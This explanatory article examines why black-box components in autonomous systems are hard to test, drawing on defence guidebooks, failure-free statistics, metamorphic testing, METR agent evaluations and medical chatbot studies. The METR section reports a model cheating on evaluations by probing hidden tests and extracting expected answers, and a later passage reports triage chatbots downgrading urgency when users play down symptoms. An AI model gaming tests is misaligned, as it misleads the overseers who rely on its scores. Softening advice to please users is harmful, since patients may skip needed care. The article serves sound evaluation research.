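# Conditions that make black-box components in autonomous systems harder to test

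## What a black-box component is and what testing it can show

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that carries out a task people delegate to it without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones, some weapons, and software agents that operate a computer for their users. Each system consists of components. In a driverless car, these include the software that interprets camera images, the planner that picks a route, and the controller that turns the wheels. A component is a black box if a tester can observe its outputs but cannot usefully inspect why it produces them.

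A team testing an autonomous system watches it in some hundreds or thousands of situations and has to infer how it will behave in the rest of its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A black-box component makes that inference less reliable, and some conditions weaken it further. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for the government teams that test military systems, lists six of these conditions: complex and dynamic tasks, dependence on human interfaces, highly variable inputs, inadequate training data, heavy reliance on the component, and rapid change. The guidance covers only military systems that act physically in the world, but none of the six conditions requires a physical body, so the same reasoning should apply to software agents.

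In the Department's usage, autonomy means the delegation of a task, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one means of performing it, so a system can be autonomous with no learned part. Labels are a poor guide to which systems will be hard to test. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI, none replied, although the Center's own count ran to several hundred. The study therefore classifies systems by function and includes any that makes decisions from information about its surroundings, whether it sets goals, judges the current situation or chooses the next action. That includes systems that are not hard to test, such as a pressure-triggered landmine.

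Software engineers also use the term "black-box testing" for tests derived from a program's specification rather than its code. They can test a program this way even when its code is readable, but with a black-box component they have few other options.

### Where the opacity comes from

In machine learning, a programmer writes the procedure by which a model learns, and a large set of examples then determines what it learns. The Department of Defense warns that direct evaluation of the result can be impossible because the patterns the model uses depend on its training data as well as on the design objectives and the code. Anyone with the file can print out the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem, according to the Department's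 companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that might brake whenever its vision component detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. On a test route where stop signs are the only things of that colour, the component would make no errors.

Conventional software can become opaque simply by being large. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense calls rule-based AI "just software" and sees nothing new in testing it. In its autonomy guidebook, published seven months later, it warns that large, complex algorithms can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even when they involve no machine learning. These statements can both be true, because an engineer can read any single rule in a large program, and still nobody may be able to foresee how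 all the rules will interact. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid any such dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped operating as intended.

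The remaining source of opacity is commercial. Porter and colleagues had encountered programmes that, to protect their algorithms, refused to tell government testers how their systems made decisions or let them fit instruments to the systems. A component that its own engineers understood was therefore a black box to the people who had to evaluate it. A contract can remove this kind of opacity, and Porter and colleagues urge the Pentagon to secure rights to the decision software and the data it generates. Such rights would help less with a large neural network, because its own developers cannot interpret it either.

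### What a known mechanism gives a tester

Engineers rarely test everything, even in simple machines. They test some points and infer the rest from what they know about how the machine works. Porter and colleagues use an aircraft as their model case. Engineers can predict from aerodynamics where the edges of the flight envelope lie, so a test team can fly close to those edges and infer that the aircraft is safe between the tested points and will fail beyond them. The team may have measured something imprecisely or left a factor unrecorded, but it has little doubt that the factors it varied are the ones that govern how the aircraft flies.

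Porter and colleagues then compare the landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both have much the same function, which is to determine whether something nearby is a valid target. Anyone who understands how a pressure plate works can tell without a test that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. For the robot, a tester would need to know which features it uses to identify a target and how it senses distance. Without that knowledge, each test result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

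It is hard to judge which situations are like the ones tested. In many parts of the world, the ground rises at the edge of a road because of a kerb, pavement or bank. Porter and colleagues point out that a car trained and tested in such places may learn to rely on that rise. It would then find the edge of the road in every test but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. At the cliff, the component would be applying the same rule as before, but the testers had been wrong about what the rule was. The mountain road would seem to them only slightly different from the test road, but it lacks the one cue on which the component relies.

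Porter and colleagues conclude that testers should look for behaviour they failed to predict, as well as bad behaviour. Unexplained success undermines a tester's inferences as much as failure does. They recommend that testers obtain and validate a model of how the system makes decisions. Where no such model exists, testers need another reason to believe that their tests were sufficient, and conventional software engineering has one.

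### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, counted in statements, branches or paths. The most demanding version in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The review *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025) notes that the aviation industry uses MC/DC to meet its software standard, DO-178C. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) takes the usual definition from Chilenski and Miller, which requires tests to show that each condition within a decision independently and correctly affects the decision's outcome.

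Suppose a program releases a vehicle's brakes if the engine is running and the door is shut. The two conditions have four combinations, and MC/DC requires testing three of them. The brakes release when both conditions are true and stay on when only one is false, so these three tests show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Testing with both conditions false is unnecessary. The proportion of combinations that need testing falls as conditions are added. Ten conditions joined by "and" have 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests are enough.

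Testing each condition in hand-written code is useful because a programmer put it there for a reason, so a test that shows the condition working correctly also confirms part of the intended design. A neural network has hardly any such conditions. Its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input, so a tester could execute nearly every line with a single photograph. A well-trained network and a useless one can run identical code and differ only in their parameter values, so full statement coverage would not distinguish between them.

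Kuhn states in *Assured Autonomy*, a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that life-critical aviation software requires MC/DC, a form of structural coverage that testers cannot use on neural networks. According to Kuhn, nearly all high-assurance testing of conventional software relies on structural coverage. Verification makes up 88 per cent of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

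Researchers have tried to build a substitute. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria that adapt the idea behind MC/DC to networks, and other researchers measure "neuron coverage", roughly the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Kuhn regards neuron coverage as an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy. One reason to doubt its value is that a unit in a trained network normally has no written requirement, so a tester who activates it has nothing to check the result against.

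Kuhn would measure coverage of the inputs instead, and the Department of Defense uses the term "coverage" in a similar way. In its guidebook, coverage concerns the range of conditions under which testers understand the system, or how much of the operating envelope the tests represent. The Department calls code coverage an important metric for software components but cautions that it does not necessarily show whether testing of the whole autonomous system is adequate.

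### The failure-free test

Statistics offers a way to say something definite about a component without looking inside it. An invented example will make the method concrete. An army runs an unmanned supply vehicle between a depot and a forward base. A camera component, trained on photographs and opaque to the testers, decides many times on each trip whether the track ahead is clear. The army wants to claim that the component gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these decisions wrong. (All figures for the vehicle are illustrative.)

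Let p be the probability that the component fails on any one decision. It gets through a single trial without failure with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The tester therefore chooses n so that a component with failure rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of trials is

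n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001 the quotient is 2,994.2, so the army needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, the number of trials is about 3 divided by p. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the same relation, with 3,000 failure-free demands for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for one below 1 in 10,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the number of trials is about 4.6 divided by p.

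The 95 per cent figure describes the test procedure, under which a component with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most one time in twenty. This is not quite the same as a 95 per cent probability that this particular component is good enough, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the two are nearly the same, and 2,994 trials without a failure are enough to reach that probability.

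A good component can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 decisions, half the rate the army allows, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The army could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 trials.

The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, on an international standard for safety-related electronics, argues that chance enters software failures through the inputs, which may well arrive at random. This is its answer to engineers who object that software cannot have a failure probability because a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input. On this view, p is the total probability, in use, of meeting any of the inputs on which the component fails. It therefore depends on both the component and its surroundings, and can change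 when the same component is used on a different road or a new version is used on the same road.

### What the calculation assumes

Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that a sizeable number of developers simply wanted to enter their hours of operation into the formula and read off a safety rating. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that this generally does not work because the conditions for using the mathematics do not hold.

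The trials must be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but they all show the same stretch of track in the same weather and light, so they are much closer to one trial than to 2,995. A program can also carry data over from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood relay an account that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator with the contents. Successive runs of such a system do not start from the same defined state, so a tester cannot simply count them as separate trials.

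The trials must also reflect real use, with each kind of input turning up as often as it will in service. Ladkin and Littlewood require the two distributions to be identical, not just similar. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode in which it routinely fails to perform its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and that combination never appears in the operating records. A new customer's inputs may match those records in every other respect but occasionally include the combination. The program will then fail, and the customer could not have learned this from the records. The program's maintainers at least know which combination to avoid, whereas there may be no one who knows this for a learned component.

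The component must stay the same. If the supplier retrains the supply vehicle's camera component after trial 2,000, the testers must start counting again from zero unless they can argue that the earlier results still apply. To make that argument, they would usually need to know how the component works.

The test oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour was correct, must also detect every failure. Suppose the army's oracle is an officer who reviews the footage and notices only half of the wrong decisions. If the officer notices no failures in 2,995 trials, the result supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of failures the officer would notice, but only 1 in 500 on the rate of all failures.

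Even where all of this holds, Ladkin and Littlewood think that statistical evaluation alone rarely justifies enough confidence in safety-critical software. Assessors usually also need to know the software's internal design, which they can't see in a black-box component.

### The six conditions

The Department of Defense lists conditions under which black-box problems become "more challenging". The table restates them in plain words and relates each to the failure-free test.

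| Condition | In plain words | Effect on the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and dynamic task | The component makes many linked decisions while the situation keeps changing | Trials are no longer independent, because one decision affects what the component meets next; failures are also harder to recognise |
| Dependence on human interfaces | Success depends on how well people and the software exchange information | Trials may not represent real use, because test staff may behave differently from the eventual users |
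| Highly variable, complicated inputs | The component meets very many combinations of circumstances | Trials may not represent real use, because a feasible sample misses combinations that occur in service |
| Inadequate training data | The examples are too few, or do not match the conditions of use | Trials may not represent real use, because test data from the same collection have the same gaps |
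| Heavy reliance on the component | The system fails when the component fails | No assumption breaks, but the tolerable p is smaller and n is larger |
| Rapid change | Inputs, scenarios, tasks or desired outputs change quickly | The component or its inputs no longer match those in the test |

The entries for variable inputs and training data need qualifying because the formula has no term for either. If the army could draw its 2,995 trials at random from the vehicle's future service, the limit would be valid even if the tracks varied widely and the training was poor. In practice, testers cannot sample future service, so they use the places and seasons available to them. The limit also applies to the average failure rate over all conditions, so a component that fails every time in dense fog can still meet a target of 1 in 1,000 if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its decisions are made in dense fog.

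The list is expert guidance. The Department describes the guidebook as a snapshot of the best information available at the time of writing, and states that it is not a directive. The guidebook does not rank or measure the six conditions, and cites no studies to support them. Three of them (a complex task, variable inputs and heavy reliance) reappear in almost the same words in its list of what makes continuously learning systems harder to test. This suggests that they are general obstacles, which would also make a transparent component harder to test, although its testers have more ways to get around them. For example, if the supply vehicle's trials include no steep descents, its engineers can calculate its stopping distance on one from the weight, the gradient and the brakes. They have no such calculation for the camera component, so they would have to find some steep descents and run more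 trials.

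## Complex and dynamic tasks

The first condition on the Department of Defense's list, a "highly complex and dynamic" task, combines two properties that cause testers different problems. A task is complex if it takes many interacting steps and has several acceptable outcomes. It is dynamic if the situation changes while the component is working, partly because of the component's own actions. Translating a long contract is complex, but the text doesn't change during the work. Keeping a car in its lane on an empty road is dynamic but fairly simple. The supply vehicle's trip is both, because its software makes many decisions on the way, can usually steer around an obstacle in several acceptable ways, and changes the camera's view with each turn of the wheels.

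The Department describes this kind of work as a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, interprets them, decides what to do, acts, and observes again. A delay, noise or a fault at one stage can escalate through the others. The Department therefore warns that a system can fail even though all its components seem to work, and that testers who give a component only ideal inputs may overestimate what the system can do.

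### Errors over a whole trip

Suppose that the vehicle's camera component makes 50 decisions on each trip about whether the track is clear, and that a single wrong one ruins the trip. (These figures are again illustrative.) If the errors are independent and the component gets 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong, the probability of a successful trip is

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951.

A component that only just meets the army's target would therefore cause about one trip in twenty to fail. The 2,995 failure-free decisions in the earlier calculation support only the claim that the component meets this target. On a longer route with 500 decisions, only about 61 per cent of trips would succeed.

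The army might reasonably want fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips to fail. With 50 decisions per trip, the error rate for a single decision, q, must then satisfy (1 − q)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.999, so q can be at most about 1 in 50,000. Testing for that rate takes 149,712 decisions without a failure, or 2,995 trips. Treating each trip as one trial with a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 1,000 also gives 2,995 trips.

Counting whole trips is safer. The trips must be independent of one another, but the decisions within a trip can be linked to any degree. The method is slow, though, since a single vehicle making two trips a day would need just over four years. The army could collect 149,712 decisions much faster by running the component on recorded footage, but the component's decisions would then not affect its next input.

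### How actions change later inputs

On a real trip, the camera component may misclassify a shadow as a rock. The planner then steers the vehicle onto the verge, where the camera records the track from an angle that is rare in the training photographs. The component is now more likely to make another error, which may take the vehicle even further from the conditions in those photographs.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for a component that learns a task of T steps by imitating an expert, such as a human driver. If the component chooses differently from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the component's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, which grows with the square of the task's length.

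A simplified worst case shows why the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the trip's length, T. At any given step, the component makes its first error with a probability of about ε. That error leads to situations the expert never got into, and the component gets every remaining step wrong. Depending on when it happens, the first error spoils anywhere from one step to all T, or about T/2 on average. Since it could happen at any of the T steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly ε × T × T/2. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, a trip of 50 steps has on average 1.25 bad steps, and a trip of 100 steps has 4.9, almost four times as many. If each error spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.1.

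Real components may do much better than the worst case. If a component always returns to familiar situations within u steps of an error, the extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows only linearly with the length of the task. A tester therefore needs to know both how often the component makes errors and how it behaves after them. Recordings of competent drivers contain little evidence of this behavior because competent drivers seldom get into the situations that follow an error.

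In an open-loop test, a component's decisions don't affect its later inputs, which limits what the test can show. For example, testers might play a steering component footage from a trip with a human driver and compare its steering with the driver's. Whatever the component chooses, the next image shows the view from the driver's position, so the component makes every decision as if the vehicle were still on the driver's course. In a closed-loop test, the real or simulated vehicle goes where the component steers, and the next image depends on where it has gone.

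Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank components in opposite orders. One steering component might put the vehicle 1 cm too far left at every decision, while another puts it 3 cm off, to the left or right at random. In the open-loop test, the first component has a third of the second's error. In a closed loop where neither component corrects its course, the first component's errors add up, and after 400 decisions the vehicle is 4 metres too far left. The second component's errors mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the vehicle is about 60 cm off course (3 cm × √400). An open-loop score averages the size of the errors and discards their direction, which matters more here.

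Closed-loop testing requires either real trips or a simulator. According to the Department, simulating the physical surroundings lets testers explore how a system interprets them and makes decisions across a wide range of environments. The simulator must produce a realistic view from wherever the vehicle ends up, including places no one has photographed. If it doesn't, the simulated images will be unrepresentative, as the images they replaced were.

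### Tests without an oracle

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still have to judge whether the vehicle had behaved correctly. An officer can usually say whether the track was clear. But if a flock of sheep blocks it, the vehicle could reasonably wait, turn back or edge around them, and two experienced drivers might disagree about which is best. Software engineers call the lack of a practical way to decide whether an output is correct the "oracle problem". The Department of Defense lists complex scenarios with no established correct solution among its data challenges.

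Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking whether outputs are consistent. The tester runs the system once, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and runs it again. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, applied the method to simulated drones. In one test, two drones flew separate 100-metre paths with no obstacles, then flew them in the opposite direction. They were just far enough apart that neither should have needed to avoid the other. The test passed if neither drone made an avoidance manoeuvre and each drone's two flights matched to within 1 metre in distance and 3 seconds in duration, so Adigun and colleagues did not need to know the correct flight time.

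In one pair of flights, the durations differed by about 7 seconds because a drone was slow to recognise that it had reached its destination. Adigun and colleagues attributed the delay to an overloaded computer, raised the tolerance for differences in duration to 10 seconds, and then saw no more failures. Their explanation may well be right, but someone still has to decide how much inconsistency is acceptable, and a tester can make a failure disappear by changing the tolerance.

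A system can also be consistently wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that calculates sines. The sine of x equals the sine of x + 2π, so a tester can check that the program gives the same answer for both without knowing the correct answer. A program that returned zero for every input would pass this check.

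Differential testing runs two systems on the same inputs and flags any difference between their outputs. If the army ran the old and new versions of its camera component on the same simulated track and only the new one stopped, the testers would know that something had changed but not which version was right. To address this, Yousefizadeh and colleagues combine differential testing with metamorphic testing, looking for situations in which one version of a driving system breaks a metamorphic relation much more severely than the other.

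Researchers tested InterFuser, a learned driving system that uses cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). In the driving simulator CARLA, they compared the version its developers had released with one they had retrained on newly collected data. They used 11 metamorphic relations from earlier research. Five required the car to slow down after a change such as nightfall, rain or the appearance of a pedestrian. The other six required its steering to stay the same when, for example, an obstacle it was avoiding changed size.

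A search program then created new test cases by selecting and recombining the scenes, and the changes to them, that produced the largest differences between the two versions. Each run was limited to 500 simulations, with each test case taking about two minutes, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated each search method ten times. Because the simulator does not behave identically every time, they ran a case twice more whenever a violation exceeded a set threshold and took the median.

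In one case, the search program started with a car approaching a junction in clear weather, then added a pedestrian on the crossing and changed the weather to rain. The original version of the system slowed down and stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. This difference is enough to show that retraining made the system worse there, even without a rule for the correct speed at that junction.

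The cases averaged 1.55 on their severity scale, against 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm. With moderate requirements for severity and variety, their method also found nearly twice as many distinct cases as either alternative. The genetic algorithm did better when they required very dissimilar cases and accepted milder ones. To make the cases more realistic, they started the search from recorded driving scenes and penalised departures from them. The cases were then 47 per cent closer to those scenes, but the search found 34 per cent fewer distinct cases and their average severity fell by 35 per cent.

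This is good evidence that the method finds regressions a tester could easily miss. It does not yield a failure rate, because the search targets the worst cases and so samples them far more often than a driver would meet them. The metamorphic relations also hold only approximately. For example, a car already driving slowly past a school can safely keep the same speed when it starts to rain, but doing so would violate the relation. If both versions would hit the same pedestrian, the search may discard the case because the difference between them is zero. Two versions of one network, trained in much the same way, are likely to share many such errors.

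Yousefizadeh and colleagues also fitted simple rules to the results to describe when the versions tend to differ, such as at a certain combination of speed and weather. At most 30 rules covered all 1,967 cases in which the versions differed. Four engineers from the driving industry rated ten of the rules, on average, 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. Testers can use the rules to decide where to look, but the rules describe only the circumstances of a difference, not what happened inside the network.

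### Software agents on long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, has directly measured how software agents' success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and times their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability of success from the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which this predicted probability is 50 per cent. This measures task difficulty, not the time the agent spends, which is usually several times shorter than the human's on tasks it completes.

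METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier work. Its steps depend on one another, as the supply vehicle's decisions do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

Long tasks are expensive to create, and METR has struggled to keep up with the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR cannot put an upper limit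 on a model's ability without enough tasks that the model fails. METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

The oracle problem affects these measurements too. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result of the evaluation depended heavily on how METR chose to score these runs.

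| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far more capable than competing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

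*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand and has no confidence interval, so it is best treated as provisional.

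Most of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria that a program could check, which probably made the agents look more capable than they are. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when scoring is based on the quality of the whole result instead of an automatic check. Part of their apparent ability to handle long tasks may therefore depend on an oracle that is easy to satisfy.

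In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from AI companies' own work that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

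### Recovery from errors

Most errors are not fatal, but the calculation with 50 decisions treats them all as if they were. Human drivers often misjudge things but rarely crash, because they notice and correct their mistakes. If autonomous systems do the same, the formula overestimates their chance of failure.

METR's data allow a rough check of whether an agent's error rate is constant. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of every task, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant error rate would put its 80 per cent horizon at about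 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. The model failed more of the short tasks than a constant rate would predict, and its success rate then declined more slowly as tasks got longer.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46 per cent of OpenAI's own research tasks of that length without help in October 2026. At a constant error rate, they would complete about 21 per cent (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimated 35 per cent.

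Recovery from errors would explain a slow decline, but so would differences between tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3 to 7 per cent of tasks. So the agent's success depends largely on which task it has, presumably because some tasks contain a step it cannot do. The agent may also be recovering from errors, but overall success rates cannot separate the two effects. Testers therefore get much less information from six runs of one task than from single runs of six different tasks.

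The objection's arithmetic is nevertheless correct. If the camera component gets 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong, between 0.1 and 5 per cent of trips will have at least one error. The share is 0.1 per cent if every decision is wrong on the trips that have errors, and 5 per cent if no trip has more than one error. Independent errors give 4.9 per cent, close to the worst case, and recovery from errors would reduce the share of trips that are ruined. But these limits hold only if 1 in 1,000 is the error rate on real trips, with feedback. If the army measured it in an open-loop test, the true rate could be higher and more than 5 per cent of trips could fail.

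Recovery improves the vehicle's chance of completing a trip without a failure, but it does little to shorten the test. For fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips to fail, the vehicle would have to recover from about 98 per cent of the component's errors. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need to see it recover from 149 errors in a row. At one error per 1,000 decisions, that would take about 149,000 decisions, almost exactly the number needed without recovery. Testing whole trips would still require 2,995 of them, because a trip on which the vehicle corrects an error already counts as a success.

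Testers can save time by causing the errors themselves. They could start the vehicle half off the track, or tell the planner that a clear track is blocked, and collect 149 recoveries in a few days. The result would then apply only to the errors they had thought of. If they understood the component, they could predict its likely errors and provoke those, but with the camera component they would first have to observe enough natural errors to know what to imitate. Software agents have an advantage here because a failed program often produces an error message and the agent can try again, whereas a vehicle that has driven off the edge of a mountain track cannot.

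## Dependence on human interfaces

When the supply vehicle's software cannot recover from an error, a person may be able to. Suppose a remote operator watches the camera feed and can stop the vehicle at any time. Before each trip, the operator enters the route and any known hazards. During the trip, the operator reads the camera component's warnings, decides how to respond, and looks for obstacles the component has missed. The trip therefore depends on how well the operator does these tasks.

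The Department of Defense warns that commanders and operators may rely too much or too little on a black-box component. A transparent component would also need capable operators, but its engineers could tell them when to distrust it. For example, operators who knew that a vehicle brakes for a certain shade of red would expect false stops near red objects. The operators of an opaque component have to learn its weaknesses from experience. If it is reliable, they see few failures to learn from, and an update can make their knowledge out of date.

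### A randomised study of medical advice

Studies of medical chatbots provide some of the clearest evidence of what is lost when people communicate with a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone has to decide whether to seek medical help, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

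Each participant received one or two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and later repeated the experiment with a second model playing the patient.

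| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who used their usual methods, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with access to a model. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, even though the model was right 95 per cent of the time.

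In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, 18 to 32 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 31 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 participants had left important information out of their first message, and only seven of these supplied more later.

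Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 per cent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models' inconsistency probably made choosing harder. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

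The participants were not ill and received only £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would. Lower effort could account for some of the gap between the models alone and the people using them, but it doesn't explain why the control group, with the same scenarios and incentives, did better at naming conditions.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

The share of a model's accuracy that is lost when people use it can vary, so a tester cannot reliably measure the model alone and apply a fixed correction. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

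Simulated patients predicted the results only slightly better. If they had been accurate stand-ins, people would have done about 10 points better on a scenario where the simulated patients did 10 points better. Instead, people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the course of action, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied far less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

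Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now two years old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models and human participants. Studies of newer models have tended not to include human participants. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest proportion of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. According to the paper, its results do not establish that patients could safely use the models unsupervised.

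Other recent work suggests that newer models still depend heavily on how a user describes the problem. *SIM-UT* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 turns of conversation between simulated users and chatbots that judge how urgently someone needs care. The chatbots, built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but tended to judge them less urgent when the user played down the symptoms. User ratings would probably not reveal this, because people who have just convinced themselves they don't need to go to hospital are likely to find a reassuring answer helpful.

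*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a similar result from a test of ChatGPT Health. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice changed were 11.7 times higher when the scenario included friends or relatives who downplayed the symptoms, though the confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The test itself may also cause some failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), another study without human participants, argues that the format of the questions affects how often a model appears to fail.

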